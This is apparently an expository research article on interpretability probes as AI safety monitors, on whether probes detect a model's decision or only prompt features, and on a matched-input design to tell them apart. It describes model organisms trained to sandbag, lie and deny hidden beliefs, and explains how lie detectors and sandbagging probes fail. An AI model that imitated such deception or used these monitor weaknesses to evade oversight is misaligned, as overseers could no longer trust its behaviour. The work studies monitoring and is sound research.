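# Holding the prompt fixed and varying the model: testing whether activations reveal a language model's decision

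## Why a probe that predicts a decision may only be reading the prompt

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, usually to predict something about what the model will do next. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Safety researchers would like to use them as monitors, because a probe that detected a coming lie or harmful action would be useful even when the model's visible output looked harmless.

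Many published probes predict behaviour well, but there is more than one possible explanation. The probe may have found an internal state that determines what the model will do. Or the prompt may make the behaviour easy to guess, and the probe may have found only information about the prompt.

### A model that may or may not check the weather

A language model generates text from a prompt, which includes the user's request and any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt). Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often a few thousand, called an activation. Each activation depends on its token and everything before it, so the activation at the last token of the prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The model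 uses the last layer's activation to score every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The numbers a model computes depend on its weights, the values that training sets. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that changes an existing model's weights, for instance to make it follow instructions. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

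Suppose a model has access to a weather service as a tool, which is a program it can run by writing a command in an agreed format. The model will normally write this command, known as a tool call, when a user asks for today's weather in Tokyo, and answer directly when a user asks why the sky is blue.

To build a probe that predicts whether a model will call a tool, an experimenter runs the model on a few hundred requests and records whether it called the tool each time. She also stores the activation $h$ from one layer at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. Then she fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ is high for requests that led to a call and low for the others, and she tests the probe on held-out requests. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a linear probe of this kind to produce a probability from the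 last prompt token, and software then begins the model's reply with a short sentence that nudges it towards a direct answer or a tool call. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that a probe predicting whether a request needs a tool had held-out accuracies of 75.3% for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B.

Accuracy is an awkward measure when one outcome is rare. If the model calls the tool on one request in ten, a classifier that always predicts "no call" is right 90% of the time. Most of the literature therefore reports AUROC (some papers write AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

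$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}),$$

with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

The problem is to distinguish a decision from an input feature. A *decision* is an internal state that is present before the output and differs according to what the model is going to do. An *input feature* is any property of the prompt that someone could compute without running the model under study or a copy of it. Examples include the length of a request and whether it contains the word "today". Needing up-to-date information is a less obvious example, but it is still an input feature because a person or a different model could judge it from the request alone.

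Suppose 100 requests led to a weather call and 100 did not. Of the first group, 90 contain "today", "now" or "tonight", compared with 10 of the second. A rule that scores a request 1 if it contains one of these words and 0 otherwise has an AUROC of 0.90, which would be respectable for a probe, yet the rule uses only the prompt. The model's activations carry the request's wording and topic because a sensible reply depends on both, so a probe can reach 0.90 by picking up the same words.

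This matters a great deal for a monitor, though it hardly matters for some other purposes. If a developer fine-tuned the model so that it made up a temperature instead of calling the service, the requests would still mention today's weather, so a probe that had only learned the topic would keep predicting tool calls.

Real models produce results similar to the weather example. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the average its activation most resembled. With Gemma 3 4B, this method picked the wrong tool for only one of 30 held-out requests. But a sentence encoder, a separate program that turns a sentence into a vector and has no access to the model under study, identified the right tool about as well. On MetaTool,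 a benchmark whose ten candidate tools resemble one another, the encoder scored 75%. Activations from three models scored between 43% and 77%, with two of the three below the encoder.

Wu and colleagues found another hint in the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models before instruction fine-tuning. They could identify the right tool from the models' activations, even though the models wrote tool calls poorly. Gemma still failed when the experimenters supplied the opening of the call, so the format was probably not the cause. The information in the activations was not enough to produce correct tool calls.

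The label was also the tool that the dataset lists as correct, which may not be the tool the model went on to call, so the probe was trained to predict a property of the request. Wu and colleagues accept that their readout may reflect only what the request is about. They base their claim that the model makes an internal choice on steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and checking whether the call changes.

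### How much the text gives away

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked whether models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. They gave yes-or-no questions from four tasks to five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They recorded activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts. Their probe was the mean activation for questions the model later answered "yes" minus the mean for those it later answered "no". They fitted it on 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. The probe worked much better on some tasks than on others.

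| Task | What the model has to judge | AUROC before reasoning (lowest and highest of five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports Understanding | whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | whether a statement follows from a description | 0.688–0.878 |

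One of the Anachronisms questions has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and any reader can answer it from those few words. A Logical Deduction question describes the order of three books on a shelf, and no single word indicates the answer. Cox and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the models need to reason. The chain of thought raised accuracy most on Logical Deduction, so the answer there presumably forms during the reasoning. That may well be right, but a probe that detected only input features would rank the tasks in much the same order, because the questions a model can answer without reasoning are mostly those whose answer is easy to find in the text.

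Other evidence suggests that the probes read more than the prompt. On Anachronisms, the models were right only 67% to 88% of the time after reasoning, but the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly, so the probes apparently tracked the models' mistakes as well as the truth. A probe that reads only the prompt could still do this if, for example, a model treats every modern-sounding word as an anachronism, because those words would then predict its errors. Steering along the probe's direction also flipped these models' answers more often than steering along random directions of equal length. The same steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, even though its Anachronisms probe scored above 0.9. A probe can therefore read information from the activations that the model's answer doesn't depend on.

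Cox and colleagues themselves think the probes find a concept whose presence determines the answer, such as plausibility or temporal consistency, rather than an explicit record of the answer to come. The temporal consistency of a sentence is an input feature by the definition above.

One way to check for this is to train a second classifier on the same labels but give it only the words of the prompt. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used such a text-only baseline in a study of Qwen3-8B, which saw part of a group conversation and either spoke up or stayed silent. The baseline used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to those that appear in many texts. Before the model began to reason, the activation probe scored 0.664 ± 0.034 and the baseline scored 0.631 ± 0.053. The words alone can therefore explain nearly all of the probe's score, which might otherwise have looked like a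 faint early decision.

After the reasoning, by contrast, the probe scored 0.976. When Mendi and Bent probed at intermediate points, the score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the chain of thought and rose sharply only at the end. They conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning. But the comparison with the baseline is flawed, because by the end the model has written several sentences about whether to speak, and the baseline never saw them. Mendi and Bent themselves warn, when they probe for the model's *reasons*, that a probe at the end of a chain of thought may simply recover what the model has just written.

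Their early result is also limited because it comes from reconstructed three-line excerpts. On full conversations, a modest signal beyond the text did appear before the reasoning.

A blunter method is to delete the text that reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), sycophancy and bias. Explicit evidence of these behaviours often appears in a system prompt or in the model's own chain of thought. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting, where a point is 0.01. The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour to test detection methods. These models never put the behaviour into words. On them, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the bias probe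 scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

A score of 0.51 is about chance. Some of that drop could come from the model organisms, since a model that learned to sandbag in training may use different internal mechanisms from one that is instructed to sandbag. The filtering experiments don't have that complication, and they support the same conclusion.

A lie detector can score highly even when the model it probes has not decided to lie. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on Llama and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters, and every probe had an AUROC above 0.98 on data like its training data. Each example in their main dataset pairs a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same query, and the system prompt contains the facts that make one true and the other false. In the basic set-up,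 humans or other AI models had written both replies in advance and the probed model only processed them, so the probes cannot have detected a decision to lie. They detected either a mismatch between a reply and the facts in the prompt or some habit of wording that deceptive replies share.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say they consider only deception that is detectable from the conversation. Their detectors did worse when the source of the text changed. At its most sensitive settings, a detector trained on pre-written replies flagged more than half of the truthful replies in an 8-billion-parameter model's own style. With Qwen models, detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful replies while catching 90% of the lies. This is roughly what one would expect if part of the score came from style. Testing whether a probe detects lying itself would require the same words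 to be a lie from one model and the truth from another.

### A decision or the next word

Some of the information in an activation does not come directly from the prompt. Just before a model writes "Tokyo", its activation must contain what is needed to produce that word. A probe at that point will predict the word, and if the word is the model's answer, the result will look like evidence that the model has made a decision.

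In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) distinguished between predicting what a model is about to write and predicting its final answer. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers, each of which appeared once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so that no surface feature marked the right one. While reasoning, a model often names a candidate that it later rejects. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they fitted one probe to predict that candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe had an accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.234 for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second had an accuracy of 0.221, barely above the 0.186 expected from a blind guess. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 0.867 and 0.240.

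They also probed for the final answer at positions around where the model writes it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer, the probe was at chance, with an accuracy of 0.182. Accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who had probed only at the best position would have reported an impressive answer probe, but it would have succeeded because the model was about to write that word.

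Han and colleagues found the reverse with Qwen3-8B on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), where the final answer was far more readable than the next mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two settings, so Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the order. Still, the result shows that a readable answer is not necessarily a settled decision, and that a probe needs checking for the difference.

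This confusion is a serious risk with tool calls, because the last token of the prompt is often also the last token before the call. Wu and colleagues begin the reply for the model, so that the next thing it writes is the tool's name. To check for the confusion, they compared their steering direction with one that only raises the score of that name. Their direction switched more calls in the middle layers but not at the last layer, so the middle-layer activations carry more information than just the next word.

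Mendi and Bent report a similar case, in which they fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-8B to answer with a single token and no reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline. The activation clearly contains information that the baseline missed. But the model's entire action is one token, and the probe reads the activation one step before it. Predicting the decision is therefore the same as predicting the next token, and it gives a monitor almost no warning.

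### The usual remedies

Researchers know about these problems, and careful papers include controls for them. Text-only baselines are probably the most informative control, but even a large improvement over a baseline can be misleading.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on the model's activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data. A baseline that measured overlap in wording scored 0.759, and a text encoder scored 0.642.

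That is a wide margin, and it supports the paper's own claim, which is about knowledge that the model fails to express. It would not be evidence of a decision, because the decision was "yes" on all 1,200 trials. The probe recovered whether the conclusion follows, which anyone can check with pencil and paper. Activations from Phi-3.5, a model from another family, did even better on the same trials (0.990). So beating a text-only baseline shows that the activations hold more than that baseline could extract from the text. The additional information may be a decision, or it may be an input feature that takes some intelligence to compute. Probes also do not always beat baselines. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten surface features of the visible answer predicted as well as the probes or better.

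The experimenter can also rewrite the prompts so that a feature she suspects no longer predicts the label. For the weather probe, she might add requests for a poem about today's weather, which need no tool, and a question about whether to take a jacket to Oslo, which probably needs one but never mentions the weather.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions tend to have a structured format that ordinary requests lack. When the experimenters varied format and genre separately, the probes responded overwhelmingly to format, and they failed on free-form prompts. Finding this depended on someone suspecting the format. Mendi and Bent similarly noticed that their examples of moments to speak came from one kind of source, while many of their examples of moments to stay silent came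 from another. When they tested within each type of scenario, the apparent early signal fell close to the text baseline.

The last common control is to shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers and a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels, and the score on shuffled labels shows how much of a result could come from such fitting. In one five-way classification by Mendi and Bent, probes on shuffled labels scored about 0.29, so the true baseline was higher than the 0.20 expected by chance. But shuffling breaks the link between label and prompt as well as the link between label and decision, so a probe that relies entirely on the word "today" will easily pass this test.

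Each of these controls covers only the input features that the experimenter listed. An experimenter can account for vocabulary, topic, format and source and still miss the feature that the probe uses. A more capable model makes this harder because it computes more properties of the text, any of which the probe might use. With a single model, no list of controls can rule out the prompt as the explanation. The model computes the activation at the last prompt token from the prompt and its weights, and the weights are the same for every request. Any difference between two such activations, including a difference in what the model has decided, therefore comes from a difference between the two prompts. Adding baselines cannot separate the decision from the wording that leads to it.

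## What the design is and what it proves

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the model instead of the prompt. Suppose the original model calls the weather service when someone asks for today's weather in Tokyo, while a fine-tuned version answers with a made-up temperature. The experimenter gives both versions the same 100 weather questions, stores each version's activation at the last token of each prompt, and trains one probe on all 200 activations to predict whether a tool call followed. The word "today" and every other feature of the prompts appear equally often in the cases with a call and the cases without one, so a probe that has learned only the topic will score at chance.

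This is a *matched-input design*: models that behave differently receive exactly the same prompts.

### One model's activation holds no more than its prompt

Write $x$ for the prompt and $m$ for the model, where $m$ covers the weights and anything an experimenter does to the activations while the model runs. The activation at the last prompt token depends on both, and so does the behaviour:

$$h = h(x, m), \qquad y = y(x, m),$$

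where $y$ is 1 if the model calls the tool and 0 if it doesn't. (For now, assume that the model always writes its highest-scoring token, so that it does the same thing on every run.) In an experiment with a single model, $m$ never changes, and $h$ is a function of $x$ alone.

Information theory has a standard result about this situation. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. The data-processing inequality states that computing something from $X$ cannot add information about $Y$:

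$$I(Y; h(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They studied BERT, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and probes that predict grammatical labels such as "noun" from those vectors. BERT computes its vectors only from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences also always give different vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the two contain the same information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would provide insights about language but none about BERT.

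They had to assume that different sentences give different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for models that generate text. If the weights start at random values and go through any finite number of ordinary training steps, then with probability one no two different prompts produce the same final activation at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because for any two prompts some choice of weights gives them different activations. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation, and training steps cannot move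 a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set of weights that do.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision. Given the activations at every position in a layer, their algorithm recovered the exact prompt by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone should be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. The guarantee can fail if someone rounds the model's numbers coarsely or deliberately gives two tokens the same vector.

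For a single model, then, the prompt and the last activation encode the same information. A sufficiently powerful reader could predict from the prompt whatever a probe can predict from the activation, including the model's decision.

Ordinary probing can still be useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply to Pimentel and colleagues with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how hard decryption is, but a reader can use only the decrypted one. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to measure usable information, which is what a limited family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. A language model processes its prompt in ways that make some properties much easier to extract.

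Their method, conditional probing, is an improvement on the text-only baseline. The usual comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's score, which penalises the activation for lacking anything that the baseline has. Hewitt and colleagues give the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Here $B$ is the baseline's description of the text, such as a list of word counts. One probe receives $B$ and the activation, the other receives $B$ and a row of zeros, and the difference in their performance is what the activation adds. In the model RoBERTa, the usual subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. But conditional probing showed that the fading part was the information available from each word alone, and that the part that depends on context lasted much deeper into the model.

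For the weather probe, conditional probing would measure how much the activation adds to a list of the request's words. The result would still depend on the choice of $B$. If $B$ were the whole prompt and the probes had unlimited power, the activation would add nothing for any model or behaviour, by the data-processing inequality. If the activation does add something in a real experiment, the model has therefore computed something from the prompt that the probe could not compute from $B$. As with Villuri and colleagues' probe, this need not be a decision.

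### Why running the same model again does not help

Models often choose tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. The same prompt can then lead to a tool call on one run and a direct answer on the next. Random sampling therefore seems to be an easy way to get different behaviour from identical prompts without a second model.

It fails because the model computes the activation at the last prompt token before it makes any random draw, so the activation is the same on every run. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, checked this with Gemma 4 31B, and the activations from 20 repeated runs matched to the last bit. Suppose the weather model calls the tool on 30 runs out of 100 with the same prompt. The activations from those 30 runs are identical to the other 70, so every comparison between them is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. A probe might correctly learn that this prompt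 has a 30% chance of a call, but it cannot identify which 30 runs will have one.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in models of this type, the activation at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Two runs of one model on the same prompt therefore have the same activations until their words diverge, and after that a reader could also see the difference in the text. To get different activations from the same text, an experimenter has to change the weights or intervene on the activations directly.

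Neuroscientists don't have this difficulty, because an animal's brain is never in quite the same state twice. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) recorded 299 neurons in four macaques, all in MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. A monkey watched a field of moving dots for two seconds, then reported their direction by looking towards one of two lights. When only a few of the dots moved together, the monkey gave different answers to the same stimulus on different trials.

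Each neuron fires most for one direction of motion. Britten and colleagues compared pairs of trials with the same stimulus, one on which the monkey reported that direction and one on which it reported the opposite, and measured how often the neuron fired more on the first. They called this the *choice probability*, which is the AUROC with the neuron's firing rate as the score. Pooled over all the neurons, it was between 0.534 and 0.557, depending on the stimulus. The effect is small, but it was highly significant because each figure is based on more than 20,000 trials.

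The dots appeared at random places, so two trials with nominally the same stimulus were not quite identical, and one might by chance have contained more motion in the neuron's preferred direction. To test whether this explained the choice probabilities, Britten and colleagues showed exactly the same dot pattern on every trial for 43 neurons, and compared these with 108 neurons from the same monkeys that they had recorded with varying patterns. They also recorded another 24 neurons under both conditions. The choice probabilities stayed above chance with identical patterns, and neither comparison showed a significant difference between the two conditions, so variation in the stimulus could not have been the source of the effect.

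With the stimulus ruled out, the difference in firing could still be either a cause or an effect of the decision. It appeared within about 50 milliseconds and stayed constant, which Britten and colleagues took as evidence that the neurons contribute to the decision. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, warn that choice probabilities may instead come from signals that other parts of the brain send back to sensory areas. Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Choice Probability*, analysed 150 estimates from 59 macaque studies. They found that choice probability depends on how long the stimulus lasts, which counts against models in which signals travel only from the senses towards the decision.

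Feedback of this kind is less of a worry in a language model, because nothing the model writes later can change an activation at the last prompt token. The activation could still predict the decision without contributing to it, as the steering results from GPT-OSS 20B suggested. Britten and colleagues calculated each neuron's choice probability from trials with one monkey, but an experimenter who wants a language model to respond differently to the same prompt must alter the model. The altered model's activations may then differ in many ways unrelated to the decision.

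### The argument, premise by premise

The design runs two models, A and B, on the same $N$ prompts, so each prompt gives two rows of data, one from each model. The argument has four premises.

1. Both models receive the same tokens, up to the point where the experimenter reads the activation.
2. On every prompt in the test, exactly one of the two models shows the behaviour, so $y(x, A) \neq y(x, B)$.
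3. The test includes both rows for every prompt.
4. The predictor receives the prompt and nothing that depends on the model.

It follows that the predictor is right on exactly one row of each pair, and so on $N$ of the $2N$ rows.

To prove this, take any prompt $x$. By premises 1 and 4, the predictor receives the same input for both rows, so it gives the same answer, $f(x)$, for both. By premise 2, the correct answer is 1 for one row and 0 for the other, so $f(x)$ is correct for exactly one of them. By premise 3, both rows count, so the predictor gets $N$ rows correct over the $N$ prompts.

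Guessing at random doesn't change the predictor's average accuracy. If it answers 1 with probability $q$ on some prompt, it has probability $q$ of being right about the model that shows the behaviour and $1-q$ of being right about the other, so on average it gets one of the two right for any $q$. Its AUROC is also 0.5. Each prompt contributes the same score once to the positive cases and once to the negative cases, so the two lists of scores are identical, and a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative case exactly as often as it scores lower.

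The proof holds however capable the predictor is, whether it is a word count, a human expert or a far larger language model. It could even be a perfect copy of model A, which would be right about all of A's rows and wrong about all of B's. Unlike the controls used with a single model, matching the prompts controls for every input feature at once, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose a probe trained on activations gets clearly more than half of the rows right on prompts it did not see in training. No predictor limited to the prompt could do that, so the activations must carry information that depends on the model and is related to the behaviour. That information may not be a decision, because the probe might only be detecting which model produced the activations.

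Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, illustrates the design. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a sealed box, and may take either the sealed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the sealed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose two players face this same situation, and one will take only the sealed box while the other will take both. A predictor that knows only the situation must make the same forecast for both players, so it will be right about just one of them. If it can also examine the players, it may be right about both, but it might do this by recognizing their faces from an earlier round and remembering what they chose.

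### Why agreements have to go

Two models rarely behave differently on every prompt. Suppose that models A and B disagree on only 40 of the 100 prompts and the experimenter keeps all 200 rows. A predictor that sees only the prompt can get all 120 rows right for the 60 prompts where the models agree, and it gets 40 of the 80 rows right for the rest. It can therefore score 160 out of 200, or 80%, without any information about either model.

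If $d$ is the fraction of prompts on which the models disagree, the prompt alone can give an accuracy of at most $1 - d/2$. AUROC is even more misleading. Suppose the prompts on which the models agree divide evenly between those where both show the behaviour and those where neither does. The best prompt-only predictor gives the first group a high score, the second a low score, and the prompts on which the models disagree a score in between. It falls short only on pairs of examples that both come from prompts on which the models disagree, so its AUROC is $1 - d^2/2$.

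| Prompts in the test | Prompts on which the models disagree | Most rows the prompt alone can get right | Highest AUROC from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 40 | 160 of 200 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 20 | 180 of 200 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 of 80 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who gave two models the same prompts, pooled their activations and reported an AUROC of 0.92 might therefore have detected only the topic of the prompts. The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to test only on prompts where the models differ. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues call these prompts the disagreement subset in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They studied three models of similar size from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and recorded whether each answered a question correctly. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics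 questions. At 80% agreement, $d$ is 0.2, as in the third row of the table.

The proof applies if the test is restricted to the disagreement subset. Restricting the training data as well is a practical choice. A probe trained on all the prompts can do well by learning little more than the topic. If it then scores 0.5 on the disagreement subset, the activations may still contain information about the decision that the probe didn't learn to use. Training only on disagreements avoids this problem, because no feature of the prompt then helps predict the label, but it leaves fewer training examples.

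### Three forms of the comparison

In the weather experiment, two models receive the same prompt and produce different outputs. This is the simplest form of the design, and its labels are easy to check because the output shows whether a model called the tool. But if the tool call begins immediately after the prompt, a probe that detects only which token comes next will classify both models correctly, so the experimenter still needs checks like those of Han and colleagues.

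The comparison can also keep the reply the same and vary whether it is true, which is the test that Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors lacked. Model organisms can provide this test. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors partly on 13 models that its researchers fine-tuned from two versions of Qwen. Each has a hidden behaviour and denies it when asked directly. One bases its responses on a hidden belief that the user is female, and another on a hidden belief that the user is male. An experimenter could ask both models whether they assume that the user is a woman, and keep the cases in which both reply "no" in the same words, which would be a lie from the first model and the truth from the second.

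In this form, a predictor that reads both the prompt and the reply will still be right about only one model in each pair. The next word is also the same for both models, so it cannot explain a successful probe, and the experimenter can safely read the activation after the reply has begun. The drawback is that nobody can observe the label. The experimenter assigns it based on what each model is believed to have learned in training. That belief may be wrong, and a model organism does not always behave as intended. *Did you lie?* left out one organism because it did not lie consistently enough to supply training data.

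Ashuach and colleagues use a third form, in which the label belongs to one model and the activations come from several. For example, they train one probe to predict from Llama's activations whether Llama will answer a question correctly, and another to predict the same thing from Gemma's activations on the same question. If Llama's activations give the better prediction, they presumably contain information about Llama that Gemma could not have inferred from the question. Gemma's activations are a much stronger baseline than word counts because they contain whatever a capable model extracts from the text. Villuri and colleagues' probe would have failed this test, since Phi-3.5's activations gave a better prediction than those of the model under study.

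The proof does not cover this form, because premise 3 fails. The test has one row for each question instead of two with opposite labels. Suppose Llama is better than Gemma at geography and worse at sport. The topic alone would then predict which model is right, even on questions where exactly one of them is. A probe given only the prompt can therefore score above 0.5, so the only evidence is the gap between the probes' scores.

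High agreement between models can hide the gap. A probe on Gemma's activations may detect that Gemma is about to succeed, which also predicts Llama's success because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore test on the disagreement subset, but they do not train on it. On those questions Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a probe trained there on Gemma's activations could learn to score well on Llama just by detecting Gemma's success and predicting the opposite.

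### What "the same prompt" has to include

Premise 1 requires everything the model has processed by the reading point to match, including text that the user never sees.

The system prompt is the most obvious case. A researcher can make a model lie by telling it to, and *Did you lie?* also evaluates detectors on models that lie under instruction. An honest copy of the same model would not have that instruction in its context, so the two contexts would differ in exactly the words that explain the behaviour. This design therefore cannot compare the same model under two system prompts. The difference in behaviour has to come from the weights or from an intervention. A backdoored model and a clean one can share a prompt if the trigger appears in both copies of it.

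The chat template is easier to overlook. Software uses it to add markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends before passing a conversation to the model. Sion reads the activation at the last of these markers, just before the answer. Two fine-tuned copies of one model normally share a template, and the experimenter can check that their token sequences are identical. Models from different families have different templates and often split words into tokens differently, so they receive the same question as different sequences. The proof still holds for a predictor that sees only the question, but a predictor that sees the full sequence could tell the models apart by their markers. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even an extra line break will almost certainly change the activation, although the change may be too small or irregular for a linear probe to use.

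Anything the model has written before the reading point is also part of its input. Two models that are going to act differently will usually reason differently too, so a probe at the end of their reasoning may recover only what they have written, as Mendi and Bent warned. The problem is acute for the model organisms in *Did you lie?*, because they openly discuss their hidden behaviour in the chain of thought before denying it in the reply.

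An experimenter can deal with this by reading the activation before the model writes anything, or by feeding the same reasoning to both models. The second option makes the texts match but changes what the experiment measures, because at least one model is then processing sentences it might never have written, and these may push it towards an action it would not have taken by itself. The experimenter would have to record the behaviour again after the shared text and keep only the prompts on which the models still disagree.

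### Varying the prompt and fixing something else

In *Before the Choice*, Sion proves a similar result for an experiment in which the prompts differ. Sion tests whether a model's activations contain information about the option it does not choose. Gemma 4 31B reads a description of a small network of paths with rewards at the ends, and answers A or B to choose its first step. A probe then predicts a point on the path Gemma did not take.

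In an early version of the design, only two points lay at the relevant depth, one on each path, so a probe that could identify the point on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. In development data, a control that used this shortcut was right about both members of 81.8% of pairs of related networks, compared with 68.8% for the probe.

Sion then built pairs of networks in which the rejected path forks. One branch leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second network in each pair swaps the two. The model's choice and the branch names stay the same. The probe also receives the activations from the places in the text where the model reads those names. In one version of the task, these places come before the first rule that differs, so the activations there are identical in both networks, which Sion confirmed to the last bit in 1,000 pairs. A decoder that receives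 only the choice, the names and these activations must give the same answer for both networks, but the correct answers differ, so it can be right about at most half of the networks.

The reasoning is the same as in the matched-input proof, but it excludes fewer explanations. Sion's prompts differ in at least one rule, and a person could work out the rewarded branch from the rules by hand. A successful probe would therefore show that the activation just before the answer reflects the changed rule, but the prompt could still explain the probe's success. Sion states this limit explicitly. The probe's accuracy was 0.521, not significantly better than chance, although similar probes had passed tests on the chosen path. When the changed rules came before the names, so that the activations at the names could differ, accuracy rose to 0.703.

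Sion also found a statistical problem that affects any experiment with pairs. The original plan counted a success when the probe was right about both members of a pair, and assumed that this would happen 25% of the time by chance, as with two independent coin tosses. But the two predictions may not be independent. Suppose a probe always gives opposite answers for the two members but assigns them at random. It will be right about both 50% of the time and wrong about both the rest of the time. When Sion simulated data of this kind with no real signal, the original rule gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the data, Sion replaced it with a rule that compares accuracy on single networks with 0.5 and treats each family of related networks as one unit. In simulations, the new rule gave false positives about 2.5% of the time or less, as intended.

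Matched-input experiments are especially prone to correlated errors across prompts, because a probe that can tell two models apart can easily give opposite answers for them. If the probe has no information about which model shows the behaviour, it may be right about both models on all 100 prompts or wrong about both every time. Testing such a probe on one pair of models with 100 prompts therefore gives only one independent result, with a 50% chance of being right.

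## The main objection: the probe may recognise the model

Suppose that in the weather experiment model A calls the tool on all 100 requests, while model B, a fine-tuned copy of A, never does. A probe then classifies all 200 activations correctly, even for requests that were not in its training data. The prompts cannot explain this, because both models received the same ones. But all the activations that preceded a tool call came from A, and the rest came from B, so a probe that only recognised which model produced each activation would score just as well.

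### Why more prompts do not help

With one prompt and two models, activations from A are labelled 1 and those from B are labelled 0, whether the label records the decision or the model. Adding prompts doesn't separate the two labels as long as A always calls the tool and B never does, so no analysis of the data can determine which one the probe has learned.

*Model identity* means which model produced an activation, as far as the activation itself gives this away. Fine-tuning would make identity very easy to detect if it moved the activations by about the same amount on every prompt. In the simplest case,

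$$h(x, A) = g(x), \qquad h(x, B) = g(x) + c,$$

where $g(x)$ depends on the prompt and $c$ is a constant vector. A linear probe with $w = -c$ then scores A above B by the same margin on every prompt:

$$w \cdot h(x, A) - w \cdot h(x, B) = \lVert c \rVert^2.$$

If this margin is large compared with the variation between prompts, the probe will be almost perfect. Testing it on new prompts won't expose the problem, because the constant is there too. The constant may have nothing to do with tool calls. For example, if all the replies in B's fine-tuning data were one sentence long, it might reflect brevity.

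### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

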